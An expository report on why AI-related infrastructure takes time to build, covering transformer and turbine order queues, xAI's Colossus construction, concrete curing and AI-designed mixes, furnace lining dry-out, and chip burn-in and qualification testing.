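| Equipment | Lead time | Estimated time without a queue | Queue's share of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | 128 weeks | 6–14 months | 50–80% |
| Generator step-up transformer | 143 weeks | 6–14 months | 55–80% |
| Gas turbine, Siemens Energy | 3 years or more | 1–2 years | At least a third |
| Gas turbine, GE Vernova, reserved in July 2026 for 2031 | 4.5–5.5 years | 1–2 years | 55–80% |

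The transformer estimates come from lead times before the shortage, when factories had spare capacity and few orders had to wait. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, puts the earlier figure at about six months, and the trade fair CWIEME Berlin puts it at 7 to 14 months for large units. The turbine estimate is cruder because, although buyers could usually get a large turbine within about two years before the boom, it is unclear how much of that time went into building it. The 2031 reservations may also make GE Vernova's queue look longer than it is, because some customers won't be ready for their turbines before then.

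A 2026 growth model that excludes order queues assumes that building a power transformer takes three months, which seems about right for the factory work alone. The manufacturer Taishan Transformer allows 6 to 10 weeks for an ordinary unit, including a week or two of design, but 6 to 12 months for custom high-voltage ones. A whole order takes longer because the customer has to approve the design and the maker has to obtain steel and components. Even a broker who denies that there is a shortage, interviewed in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, promises a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the first drawings. Some of that time is probably spent waiting in parts suppliers' queues.

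Few of the orders on a transformer maker's books are under construction at any one time. According to *Powering the Future* (Patel, 2026), Hitachi Energy, the world's largest maker of power transformers, delivers more than 1,000 a year from 13 factories, or about 77 per factory. By Little's law, the average number of orders in a system equals the rate at which they leave it times the average time they spend in it. A factory that makes 77 transformers a year and spends 13 weeks on each therefore has about 19 under construction. If its customers wait the average 128 weeks, it has about 190 orders on its books, including about 170 that it hasn't started building.

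### Winding, drying and filling a transformer

Manufacturers build only about 1.3 large power transformers per design, according to Pereira's slides for the American grid operator PJM, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (2026). Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process* explains that much of the work remains manual because there is so little repetition.

To build a transformer, workers first stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, then wind insulated copper into coils. S&P Global describes skilled staff doing the winding by hand. A factory with enough winders and machines can make several coils at once, but each coil has to be wound one turn at a time.

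The next step is to dry the paper and pressboard that keep the turns of copper apart. At room temperature these materials hold 8–10% moisture by weight, according to the manufacturer Virginia Transformer. Ten tonnes of insulation would therefore contain 800 to 1,000 kg of water, which weakens the insulation and makes it age faster. To remove it, workers put the whole core and its coils into a vacuum chamber, where a hot vapour condenses on the insulation and heats it evenly. Because the chamber contains almost no oxygen, the paper can be heated to as much as 130°C without harm, according to Your Electrical Guide, so it dries faster than in hot air.

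Even so, a large transformer needs days in the chamber, because water deep inside the insulation has to diffuse to the surface. The time this takes is roughly

drying time ∝ thickness² / rate of diffusion

so a board twice as thick takes about four times as long. Extra staff can't speed this up, and more heat would eventually damage the paper. A designer could use thinner layers, but only where the voltage allows it.

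Once the unit is dry, workers quickly lower it into its steel tank so it doesn't absorb moisture from the air. They fill the tank with oil slowly, under vacuum, because gas bubbles can cause electrical discharges inside the transformer. The oil then needs time to soak into the paper before high-voltage tests can begin. If the transformer fails a test, workers may have to drain it, lift out the core and coils, repair them and dry them again.

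Suppose a 13-week build consists of 3 weeks of drying, soaking and testing, and 10 weeks of work that people do in two eight-hour shifts, five days a week. Robots working at the same pace around the clock would finish those 10 weeks of work in less than 5. The build would then take about 8 weeks instead of 13, a small saving for a customer who waits 128 weeks. But with enough steel, drying chambers and test bays, the factory could also make about twice as many transformers a year, which would shorten the queue.

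### Casting turbine blades

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades nearest the flame, where the gas is hotter than the metal's melting point. Air flowing through narrow channels inside the blades and a ceramic coating on the outside keep them from melting. Manufacturers cast many of these blades as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals.

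A foundry starts with a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and moulds wax around it in the shape of the blade. Workers or robots dip the wax into ceramic slurry several times, letting each layer dry. They melt out the wax, pour in molten alloy and lower the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that one crystal grows from the bottom to the top. At 3 mm a minute, a 30 cm blade takes 100 minutes. If the mould moves too fast, other crystals form and the blade is scrap. The foundry then dissolves the core and heats the blade for hours to even out the alloy. Machinists grind the root that fits into the rotor, and the blade gets its coating.

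None of the steps in making a gas turbine blade takes years, but only a few foundries can cast the blades well, and jet engine makers compete for the same capacity. More furnaces would increase output, but each blade would still take as long to make. A new foundry would also start with low yields because it would have to learn how its own furnaces cool each shape of blade.

### Why the queues clear slowly

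Siemens Energy took orders for 15 GW of gas turbines in one quarter of 2026. If its backlog of nearly 70 GW equals about three years of deliveries, it was delivering about 6 GW a quarter, so its queue was growing fast. The company thinks demand could stay elevated through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

Clearing a backlog quickly takes far more capacity than keeping up with new orders. Suppose a transformer maker has 250 orders waiting and receives 110 new ones a year. If it expands its output to 130 a year, the backlog takes twelve and a half years to clear. If it expands to 160, the backlog takes five years, but afterwards almost a third of its capacity stands idle.

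Demand for grid equipment was flat in the past decade and some factories closed, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), so companies now worry that the boom will be another short one. Hitachi Energy adds transformer capacity only when it has customers to back it, according to Semafor. Doubts about future sales therefore cause part of the wait for a transformer, and better engineering would not remove those doubts.

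The doubts are reasonable, because the shortage depends a good deal on how many data centres companies build. A Johns Hopkins University study described by Tuddenham found that the United States would be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stayed high. If demand grew modestly, the country would have enough transformers but not enough other grid equipment.

A transformer maker that does decide to expand faces its own delays. Hitachi Energy's head of transformers told pv magazine that specialised factory equipment takes two to four years to arrive. New engineers need training in custom designs. The special steel for the cores is also scarce, and only one American mill makes it. Siemens Energy's new factory in North Carolina should open in early 2027 and Hitachi Energy's in Virginia in 2028. Each will then have to train new winders as it ramps up, and some early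 units will probably fail their tests.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robot makers with unlimited money, but ordinary human managers and workers, could build new factories in six to nine months in China and in two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the US is quicker, at six to ten months. They also point out that the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in the Second World War, with enormous government funding.

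### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

Elon Musk's AI company xAI also saved time by starting with an existing building. In 2024 it put 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips into a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and named the cluster Colossus. Musk announced at the start of September that the whole job had taken 122 days. According to xAI, others had told it to expect 24 months.

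Besides the building, xAI had a head start on chips, which were scarce at the time. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send xAI and his social network X thousands of chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Redirecting the chips shortened the wait for xAI and X by lengthening Tesla's, without increasing the total supply.

Electricity was the bigger problem. Musk said in a June 2025 talk that the cluster needed 150 megawatts (MW) and the building had about 15. xAI rented trailer-mounted generators and a large share of the country's mobile cooling equipment. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's power, approved a 150 MW connection in November 2024, and the substation for it was ready around May 2025. Counting back 122 days from the September announcement puts the start of work in early May 2024. Waiting for the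 full grid connection would have taken about a year, so the rented equipment cut the time to roughly a third.

The generators could not power the data centre alone. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, which can change the cluster's power demand by many megawatts in a fraction of a second, faster than a turbine can adjust its output. So xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries, which absorb power during the pauses and release it when the chips start calculating again.

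This shortcut works for only a few buyers at a time, because the stock of mobile generators is limited. pv magazine (2026) reports that more data centre developers now plan to generate power on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. They then have to wait for turbines instead. Other buyers order early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the deal to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The same newsletter estimates that a data centre building takes roughly two years to construct, so a developer who orders a transformer six months before starting work may lose no time.

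### Permits, pollution and expansion

Part of xAI's speed came from running turbines before it had air pollution permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site from aerial images in spring 2025. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the largest industrial source of these gases in Memphis. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and were already close to several polluting industries.

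The county health department said that turbines on a site for less than a year did not need a permit. The law centre disagreed, and in June 2025 gave notice on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, that it intended to sue. In July the department issued a permit for 15 turbines. Air tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but critics pointed out that they did not measure ozone. A normal permit process would have delayed xAI, but it would also have settled, before the turbines started, how much pollution the neighbours had to accept.

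xAI kept building at a similar pace. By its own account, it doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. In 2025 it bought a warehouse in Memphis for a second cluster, Colossus 2, and the site of a former power station in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, where it installed more turbines. Musk said in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was the first training cluster to run at a gigawatt. The research group Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that its cooling equipment could then handle only about 350 MW. In 2026 Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines in Southaven, and the NAACP sued xAI over turbines that had already been running there without one.

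### Testing 100,000 chips as one machine

Nvidia says training on Colossus began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Musk announced the start of training on 22 July 2024, so the first rack probably arrived in early July, and the full cluster came online about two months later.

A cluster can fail even if every chip works, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the slowest one holds up all the others. xAI has not published its acceptance procedure, but operators of large clusters generally start by testing single servers. After a burn-in to expose weak components, they check each server's calculations and memory. They then measure the error rate on each network link, and have larger and larger groups of servers add up numbers across the network to see whether the speed holds. The last test is usually a trial training run.

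The choice of tests greatly affects how long it takes to find a fault. Colossus had about 12,500 servers with eight chips each. If engineers look for one slow server by testing half the suspects at a time, they need up to 14 rounds. If they instead test all the servers in pairs at the same time, the first round identifies the slow pair, and a second round with new partners shows which of the two servers is at fault.

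Some faults are in the settings. Musk recalled that the team spent nights debugging network cables, and that one problem was a mismatch in the BIOS, the basic software that starts each server. Once somebody suspects the BIOS, a program can compare the settings on every server within minutes. Most of the delay in such a case comes from not knowing the cause. Each round of testing takes minutes or hours, far less than in a chip factory.

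Failures continue after a cluster has been accepted. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, mostly due to hardware. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes. Operators therefore save the state of the training run often and keep spare servers ready, so a cluster can do useful work long before its engineers have found every weak part.

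### What AI could change

AI systems could probably shorten those two months of installing and testing servers considerably, because much of the work is tracing faults through logs and settings. A two-year wait for a transformer would be harder to shorten, although several parts of that wait depend on information.

The easiest gain may come from changing how utilities buy equipment. Patrick Tarver, the broker in POWER's article, argues that approved-vendor lists and layers of internal approval lead utilities to overlook capable suppliers. Tarver has an interest in saying this because he sells transformers, and POWER notes that utilities have legitimate technical and legal reasons to be careful. But a system that could check a little-known maker's designs and test records in a day would make it easier to use whatever spare capacity exists. Turbine buyers are also looking beyond the usual companies.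 *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes how the shortage has brought the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia back to the United States.

Standard designs could save more. The German substation builder Kaufmann Electric told pv magazine that one transformer design now fits about 80% of its projects. A maker that repeats a design can skip most of the engineering, order parts in bulk and automate some of the winding. It can also build transformers before it has buyers for them, because a unit one customer cancels will suit another. AI could help by redesigning each substation around a standard transformer, a task for which utilities may not have enough engineers' time today. Semafor reports that technology companies are already willing to accept standard equipment for their data centres.

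The Johns Hopkins researchers also suggest fitting existing transformers with cheap sensors that measure their load. A utility that knows how hot each transformer runs can safely put more power through some of them and postpone buying new ones. Software could then decide hour by hour how to share the load. Fewer orders would shorten the queue for other buyers.

Better scheduling inside a transformer factory would raise output if it kept the bottleneck busy. If the drying chamber is the bottleneck, the factory needs the next set of coils ready whenever the chamber is free, but winding coils faster than that would not help. Scheduling can recover only the time the chamber now stands idle, so a factory whose chamber is already busy 90% of the time could raise its output by at most 11%.

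To increase transformer output further, the industry needs more factories. AI could design them quickly, and trained robots could replace the winders, who now take years to learn the job, if there were enough of them. But the new factories need drying chambers and winding machines, and the makers of that equipment have queues too. Suppose the equipment makers need nine months to expand, the transformer factory then needs nine months to install its machines and ramp up, and the first transformer takes three months to build. The first extra transformer would arrive after 21 months, even if nobody had to wait for a decision or a permit. If the equipment makers already had spare capacity and could deliver in three months, it would arrive after 15 months.

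## Concrete and furnace linings: waiting for materials to cure and dry

The insulation inside a transformer has to dry before anyone can test it, and two materials in the plant itself also need time. Concrete foundations have to harden before they can carry machines, and the heat-resistant linings of furnaces have to dry before operators can run the furnaces hot. Waiting for concrete mostly delays construction, while drying a lining is part of commissioning. Part of each wait is physically necessary, but builders add a good deal of time to both because they can't see what is happening inside the material.

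### Why builders wait 28 days

Concrete is sand and gravel held together by cement paste. It hardens because the cement reacts with water to form a solid gel (*hydration*), not because it dries out. *Curing* means keeping the concrete moist and warm enough for hydration to continue. The reaction is fast in the first days, then slows as the gel surrounds the remaining cement and water takes longer to reach it. Suppliers often replace part of the cement with slag from ironmaking or fly ash from coal power stations, which react more slowly but add strength later.

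Engineers measure concrete's strength by crushing test cylinders, and in the United States they report it in pounds per square inch (1,000 psi is about 6.9 megapascals). In a demonstration by Practical Engineering (2025), day-old cylinders crumbled under the press, though concrete of that age can bear a person's weight and builders can sometimes remove its moulds. Concrete reaches about 75% of its 28-day strength after seven days, according to the National Precast Concrete Association.

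Testing concrete at 28 days is a convention and doesn't mark a physical change in the material. The industry needed a common age for comparing test results, and four weeks is convenient because the test falls on the same weekday as the pour. According to the American Concrete Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the American building code uses 28-day strength unless the construction documents specify another age. Texas normally checks paving concrete at seven days. TxDOT's *Job Control Testing* lets contractors propose four-day tests to open a road sooner, but warns that earlier tests may be less reliable.

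Some specifications forbid installing or using a concrete part before it is 28 days old. The National Precast Concrete Association calls this a misunderstanding that causes needless delay. Its members have an interest in saying so, because they sell parts that are often strong enough after a day. But the argument is sound, because concrete may be strong enough for the next job on a building site long before the 28-day test.

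### Estimating strength from temperature

Hydration speeds up with temperature, so the age of a slab is a poor guide to its strength. The *maturity method* corrects for this by converting the slab's temperature history into an *equivalent age*, the time the same concrete would have needed at a reference temperature to become equally strong:

equivalent age = sum of exp[−(*E*/*R*) × (1/*T* − 1/*T*ref)] × Δ*t*

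Here Δ*t* is a short interval, *T* is the concrete's temperature during it and *T*ref is the reference temperature, both in kelvin. *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and *E* is an activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. NRMCA (2021), the American ready-mix concrete association, suggests 42,000 joules per mole for concrete made with ordinary cement.

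State highway agencies more often use an older rule, which multiplies the degrees above a base temperature by the time spent at each temperature and adds up the results. The table applies both methods to a slab that would be strong enough for the next job after three days at 20°C, with 0°C as the base temperature.

| Concrete temperature | Days needed, equivalent age | Days needed, older rule |
|---|---|---|
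| 5°C | 7.6 | 12 |
| 10°C | 5.5 | 6 |
| 20°C | 3 | 3 |
| 30°C | 1.7 | 2 |

At 10°C the slab needs more than three times as long as at 30°C. The two rules give fairly similar results at moderate temperatures but different results in the cold, where NRMCA considers the first more accurate.

To use the method, technicians first crush cylinders of the same mix at several ages and plot strength against equivalent age. They then bury temperature sensors in the real slab and read its strength off the curve. This is better than testing cylinders alone, because a large slab heats up as it hydrates and is exposed to sun and wind, while the cylinders sit in standard conditions. FHWA, the US highway agency, describes the method as a way to predict strength up to 14 days. Later estimates are less reliable, partly because concrete that cures hot can end up weaker than concrete that cures slowly. The sensors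 also can't detect that a truck delivered the wrong mix.

### Ways to harden concrete faster

The most direct way to speed up hardening is to add heat, with steam, heated moulds or insulating blankets. By the equivalent-age formula, concrete hardens as much in about nine hours at 60°C as in three days at 20°C, but 60°C is far above the ordinary temperatures the formula is meant for, so the estimate may be inaccurate.

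Too much heat can crack concrete. Concrete expands by roughly 10 millionths of its length per degree, so if the core of a thick foundation is 30°C hotter than the surface, it tends to expand 0.3 mm more per metre. This stretches the surface, and young concrete tears easily. Engineers commonly try to keep the difference below about 20°C. On thick pours they often have to cool the core or insulate the surface, because hydration already produces too much heat. The core can take weeks to cool.

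Curing concrete at too high a temperature can also cause damage that may not appear for years. In normal curing, a mineral called ettringite forms while the concrete is still soft enough to make room for it. Above about 70°C, much of the ettringite can't form or breaks down. If the hardened concrete later gets wet, ettringite can form then, and it expands and cracks the concrete from within. Concrete with this problem can easily pass its 28-day strength test, so producers limit the curing temperature instead of relying on that test.

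Accelerators are chemicals that speed up hydration without outside heat. The cheapest, calcium chloride, makes steel reinforcement rust, so builders use other kinds in reinforced concrete. Rapid-setting cements have a different chemistry and can carry traffic within hours, so they are popular for repairing roads and runways. They cost more, and unless the crew adds a retarder, they may stiffen in 20 minutes or so, leaving little time to level a large factory floor.

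Builders can also have beams, walls and floor panels cast in a factory while they prepare the site, so the concrete cures without holding up construction. Cranes then lift the parts into place, and the crew fills only the joints with fresh material. Large foundations are harder to make this way because they are heavy and have to fit the ground beneath them.

### Meta's first AI-designed mixes

Another option is to find a better concrete recipe using ordinary ingredients. Meta, which builds data centres, has worked on this with the University of Illinois since before 2022. Its main aim was to reduce carbon emissions by using less cement, though doing so tends to slow early hardening.

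Ge, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers*, trained a neural network on 1,030 published strength measurements and used it to generate 60,000 recipes for each of several curing ages. They made five of the recipes in the laboratory, cutting the dose of one additive to a quarter because modern versions of it are different. All five passed their 28-day targets within seven days, and by day 28 they were at least twice as strong as required.

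The supplier, Ozinga, adapted one recipe to cold weather and the materials it could get. In March and June 2021, it used the mix to pour slabs for a temporary office and a guard house at Meta's data-centre site in DeKalb, Illinois. The slabs met their formal requirements, but the March pour hardened more slowly than the builders wanted. According to ENR's *Meta Tests AI-Developed Lower-Carbon Concrete on Data Center Project*, Meta typically wants 3,000 psi after five days, and the mix reached 2,650.

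### From DeKalb to Rosemount

Meta and the university therefore made early strength a target of the search. In *Sustainable Concrete via Bayesian Optimization*, Ament, Witte and colleagues (2023) looked for recipes with high strength after one day, high strength after 28 days and low emissions, using the same kind of search that Lam's algorithms used for etching recipes. Their model predicts how the strength of each recipe changes over time. They added artificial data points with zero strength at the moment of pouring, because otherwise the model could predict nonsense for the first hours.

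No single recipe is best on all three goals, so the algorithm looks for a set of compromises, recipes that nobody can improve on one goal without doing worse on another. It scores a proposed batch by how much the batch is likely to extend that set. It might therefore test a slightly weaker mix with far lower emissions, but not a mix that is worse than a known one in every respect.

*BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes the enlarged data set of 123 mixes. Of these, 69 were mortar, which has no gravel, and 54 were concrete. The team developed the mixes in six phases. In the fifth, they used the algorithm to propose new concrete mixes, and in the sixth they adjusted the most promising ones. They crushed concrete samples after 1, 3, 5, 14 and 28 days.

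Meta and its supplier Amrize used this approach for a data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. Accounts differ on how many mixes the search needed. ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center* reports 18 physical trials, while Bushman (2025) writes in *Recipe for success* that the model began to perform well for the Minnesota materials after about 60 concrete mixes. The lower figure may count only the last part of the search.

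The table compares the strengths. The Rosemount figures come from the Slag Cement Association's *Meta AI-Designed Mix for Rosemount Data Center*. The March ranges cover the two halves of one pour.

| Age | DeKalb, March 2021 (psi) | DeKalb, June 2021 (psi) | Rosemount (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Not given | Not given | Over 2,000 |
| 3 days | 1,620–1,936 | 1,960 | Not given |
| 5 days | 2,650–2,667 | Not given | Not given |
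| 7 days | 3,510–3,540 | 2,940 | Not given |
| 28 days | 6,970–7,592 | 6,260 | Nearly 7,000 |

The Rosemount mix was stronger after one day than the DeKalb mixes were after three, though their final strengths were similar. Different cement, additives or weather may explain part of the gap. Such comparisons are only a rough guide, since DeKalb's cylinders from the hot June pour were weaker at seven days than those from the cold March pour. Ozinga varied the additives with the temperature, and cylinders often cure in milder conditions than the slab.

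ENR reports that the Rosemount mix reached 4,000 psi 43% faster than the original mix. If the original took seven days, that could mean four days (43% less time) or just under five (a rate 43% higher). Bushman instead describes the new mix as 43% stronger at an early age. Meta (2026), like ENR, reports a gain in speed. It also says the mix reduced cracking risk by nearly 10%. That figure is probably the 9.5% reduction in drying shrinkage that ENR mentions, but shrinkage is only one cause of cracks.

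So far the mix has had a modest role. Amrize's *Concrete, now with AI. See how at the new Meta data center* reports that 570 cubic yards were poured. In a slab six inches thick, that would cover about 31,000 square feet, or 4% of the 715,000-square-foot campus. ENR wrote in 2025 that builders were using the mix across the campus, but in March 2026 Meta still described its use in one section of a slab and said it now qualified for other areas. According to ENR, the mix took a week off the schedule for placing concrete. That would shorten a two-year building project by about 1%, but only if the next crews were ready to start a week earlier.

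### What better predictions can replace

The algorithm reduces the number of recipes to test, but Ament and colleagues point out that nobody can speed up a test of 28-day strength, which by definition takes 28 days. Meta (2025) says the search found slab recipes better than the industry's standard low-carbon ones within two rounds. If the team waited for the full results each time, those rounds took at least eight weeks. A team in a hurry could choose the second batch from the five-day results and use the later results as a check.

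Nishant Garg, who leads the Illinois work, told Bushman that waiting a month before designing the next recipe is one of the painful things about concrete. His laboratory has developed a five-minute test that predicts how well a cement substitute will perform at 28 days. It could screen out poor ingredients, but it doesn't test the finished concrete.

Predictions are not yet accurate enough to replace strength tests. The typical error of the model by Baten and colleagues was 820 psi at 28 days. If its errors follow a bell curve, an engineer who wants to be 90% sure of reaching 4,000 psi needs a recipe with a predicted strength of about 5,050 psi. The error at one day was 540 psi, which is large given that one of their mixes had a one-day strength of 710 psi and another 2,200 psi. The model may also predict poorly for ingredients from other suppliers. Meta says the AI does not change laboratory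 validation, field trials or engineering sign-off.

Durability takes even longer to check. The university also cast samples for 56- and 90-day tests of resistance to sulphates, salts in soil that can attack concrete. A better model might predict these results too, but somebody first has to collect data from slow tests like these to train it.

### Why a new furnace lining can burst

Furnaces, boilers and many chemical reactors have a *refractory lining*, a layer of brick or special concrete that protects the steel shell from heat. Workers often pour the lining in place like ordinary concrete and let it set. The set lining contains free water in its pores and water chemically bound in the cement. *Curing and Dryout of Refractories*, from the American refractory maker HWI, explains that both have to be removed before the lining goes into service.

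If the lining heats too fast, the water turns to steam faster than the steam can escape. Steam in contact with water has a pressure of about 1 bar at 100°C, 16 bar at 200°C and 86 bar at 300°C. The pressure can reach 3,000 psi (about 207 bar) at 700°F (371°C), according to Heat Treat Today's *Safeguarding Refractory Installation*. A new lining can crack at a much lower pressure. Some of the steam also moves towards the cooler side, condenses and blocks the pores. Uneven heating adds further stress. A lining that fails can throw pieces several metres.

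Makers of refractories therefore publish *dry-out schedules*. For one group of materials, AGC Ceramics recommends heating at 30–50°C an hour to 900°C, which takes 18 to 29 hours, and then holding that temperature for several hours. Dense poured linings usually need more care, with pauses to let the water escape. The National Insulation Association's *Drying Refractory in Steam-Generating Boilers* gives a rule of one hour's hold per inch of thickness for simple linings outside boiler walls. The table applies that rule to a hypothetical lining 200 mm (about eight inches) thick. It illustrates a typical schedule and is not a substitute for the maker's own.

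| Stage | Temperature | Rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 to 120°C | 20°C an hour | 5 |
| Hold while free water leaves | 120°C | None | 8 |
| Heat | 120 to 350°C | 20°C an hour | 11.5 |
| Hold while bound water leaves | 350°C | None | 8 |
| Heat | 350 to 900°C | 50°C an hour | 11 |
| Total | | | 43.5 |

HWI allows its linings, once properly dried, to be reheated at 100°F (56°C) an hour. At that rate the hypothetical lining would reach 900°C in about 16 hours, so removing the water adds about 28 hours to the first heat-up. The lining also has to set before drying begins, and HWI requires extra time or heat for this at temperatures below 60°F (16°C).

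### Drying a lining faster

Part of the 28 hours is the time water needs to travel through the lining, and the rest is a safety margin. Suppose a faster schedule saves 20 hours, but a burst lining would take three weeks, or 504 hours, to replace. The faster schedule saves time on average only if it raises the chance of a burst by less than about 4 percentage points. An operator who doesn't know the risk will sensibly choose the slow schedule.

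Better measurements can reduce that uncertainty. Heat Treat Today warns that an operator who watches only the coldest part of the lining may heat the hottest part too quickly, while one who watches only the hottest part may leave water in the cold areas. Adding sensors is an inexpensive solution. *Development of Internal Pressure Monitoring System for Control of Explosive Spalling* (Hipps, 1982) describes work on measuring the steam pressure directly, so that operators could adjust the heating to conditions in the lining. Operators without such a gauge rely on cruder signs, such as visible steam. HWI tells them to stop heating, or cool down, if they see a lot of it.

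To help the steam escape, makers also mix in plastic fibres that melt during the first hold and leave fine channels. If the lining is colder than the operator thinks, the fibres don't melt, and the lining may burst at the next stage. Operators can also bring in fresh air, since air already full of moisture takes up less steam. For a faster heat-up, BIC Magazine (2018) recommends replacing the air in the furnace at least 30 times an hour.

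Builders can avoid most of the wait by using a different material. Fired bricks contain almost no water, though bricklaying is slow and the mortar still has to dry. Some newer poured linings use a silica binder instead of cement, so they hold less bound water and let steam out more easily. Factories can also cast and dry large blocks in advance. According to Heat Treat Today, these blocks need a longer bake, but this can happen while builders are working on the furnace.

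### How much of the waiting is chemistry

For a given recipe and temperature, chemistry determines how long concrete takes to become strong enough for the next job, usually days. Reasoning cannot shorten this time once the concrete is in place. If builders wait longer than this for a fixed date, they do so as a precaution, and temperature sensors can eliminate much of the extra wait.

Suppose a contract requires builders to wait seven days before installing machines on the slab in the maturity table. At 20°C, builders using sensors could start four days earlier. At 5°C the slab needs 7.6 days, so they would wait longer than the contract requires. Better information can therefore save time, but in cold conditions it makes the work safer by preventing builders from starting too early.

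Mather (1976), in *How Soon is Soon Enough?*, argued that builders should know whether concrete is good before it leaves the mixer. If the supplier has used the right materials in the right proportions, Mather reasoned, later tests only confirm the result. AI could help by checking the weight and moisture of every ingredient in every batch. This would catch a wrong mix, which temperature sensors miss, but a crew could still spoil good concrete by letting it dry out or freeze.

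When a factory casts concrete parts, their hardening time determines how many moulds it needs. A factory that makes 100 wall panels a day, each of which spends a day in its mould, needs 100 moulds. If hardening took half a day, it would need only 50. In either case, a builder who can use standard panels from stock doesn't have to wait for them to cure.

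## Burn-in and lifetime tests for chips

A chip that works when it leaves the factory may still fail a month or six years later. Chipmakers guard against this with two main tests, both of which speed up ageing with heat and high voltage. *Burn-in* stresses the chips a company is about to sell, usually for a few hours to a couple of days, so that weak ones fail before customers get them. *Qualification* stresses a sample of chips for weeks to show that chips made with the same design and process can last for years.

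*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, divides a product's life into three periods. In the first weeks or months, units with hidden flaws fail at a high but falling rate. The rate then stays low and roughly constant for most of the product's life, and failures in this period are often called random. Finally the materials wear out and the rate climbs again. Burn-in targets the early failures, while qualification mostly tests for random failures and wear-out.

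### Burn-in

Semiconductor Engineering's *Easing the Stress for Package-Level Burn-In* describes the usual method, in which packaged chips sit in sockets in an oven for 24 to 48 hours. Makers burn in most AI and safety-critical chips but rarely consumer ones. If very few chips fail in the first three months or so, a maker may burn in only 10% or 20% of its output. Burn-in can also damage good chips through overheating or excess voltage, so makers want to do no more of it than necessary.

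Burn-in takes a day or two, which is short compared with the three months an advanced chip spends in the factory, so it hardly delays the first shipment. But it can limit output, because a company that ships 10,000 chips a day and burns in each one for 48 hours needs 20,000 sockets.

Cooling can be a tighter limit. In *Burn-In at an Inflection Point*, a talk at a chip-testing conference, Israni (2026) gives the example of a wafer with 80 AI chips that each draw 350 watts during a two-hour burn-in. Together they would produce 28 kilowatts of heat, but current equipment can remove only about 3.5. That is enough for ten chips at a time, so the wafer takes 16 hours. Israni also suggests running a quarter of each chip's circuits at a time, so that 40 chips fit within the limit. But if every quarter needed two hours, the wafer would still take 16. Better cooling, more machines, or evidence that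 a shorter burn-in catches the same flaws would help.

Software can reduce the number of chips that need burn-in. The chipmaker NXP applies a high voltage to chips while they are still on the wafer, then uses algorithms to pick out suspicious ones, such as those near the wafer's edge or with unusual measurements. Only these get normal burn-in. Yu (2026), of the equipment maker SEMICS, warns that replacing real burn-in with a "virtual" one risks throwing away good chips.

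### The 1,000-hour test

Engineers call the main qualification test *high-temperature operating life*. *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), from the chip industry's standards body, JEDEC, sets out the usual version. Engineers run 77 chips from each of three production batches for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at or above 125°C and the maximum rated voltage. The design passes if none of the 231 chips fails. A 2025 edition has replaced this one, but Semiconductor Engineering still gave 1,000 hours at 125°C as the test for car chips in July 2025.

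The samples have to come from the factory and process that will make the product, and they go through burn-in first if the product does. A company therefore can't complete this test early with chips from a pilot line. If it later changes the process in a way that could affect reliability, it has to qualify the chip again, which is another reason to freeze the process during ramp-up. But a new chip that closely resembles a qualified one may need samples from only one batch.

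A six-week test need not delay sales by six weeks, because a company can start its first large batches the day the test begins and have the result before those chips are finished. If the test fails, it may have to scrap them. A failed test also causes a much longer delay, because it adds a whole learning cycle of four and a half months (three months in the factory and six weeks of testing), plus the time needed for diagnosis. Using AI to prevent one failed qualification would therefore save more time than using it to halve the length of the test.

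### How six weeks can stand for nine years

Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical changes that wear chips out. Engineers estimate by how much with the *Arrhenius equation*, which has the same form as the equivalent-age formula for concrete:

acceleration factor = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

Here *E* is the activation energy, in electronvolts (eV), of whatever causes the failure, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin. For a chip that runs at 55°C in use (328 K) and 125°C in the test (398 K), an activation energy of 0.7 eV gives a factor of about 78. The 1,000 hours of testing are then equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or about nine years.

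The result depends heavily on the activation energy, which NIST says typically ranges from 0.3 or 0.4 eV to 1.5 eV or more.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use that 1,000 hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years |

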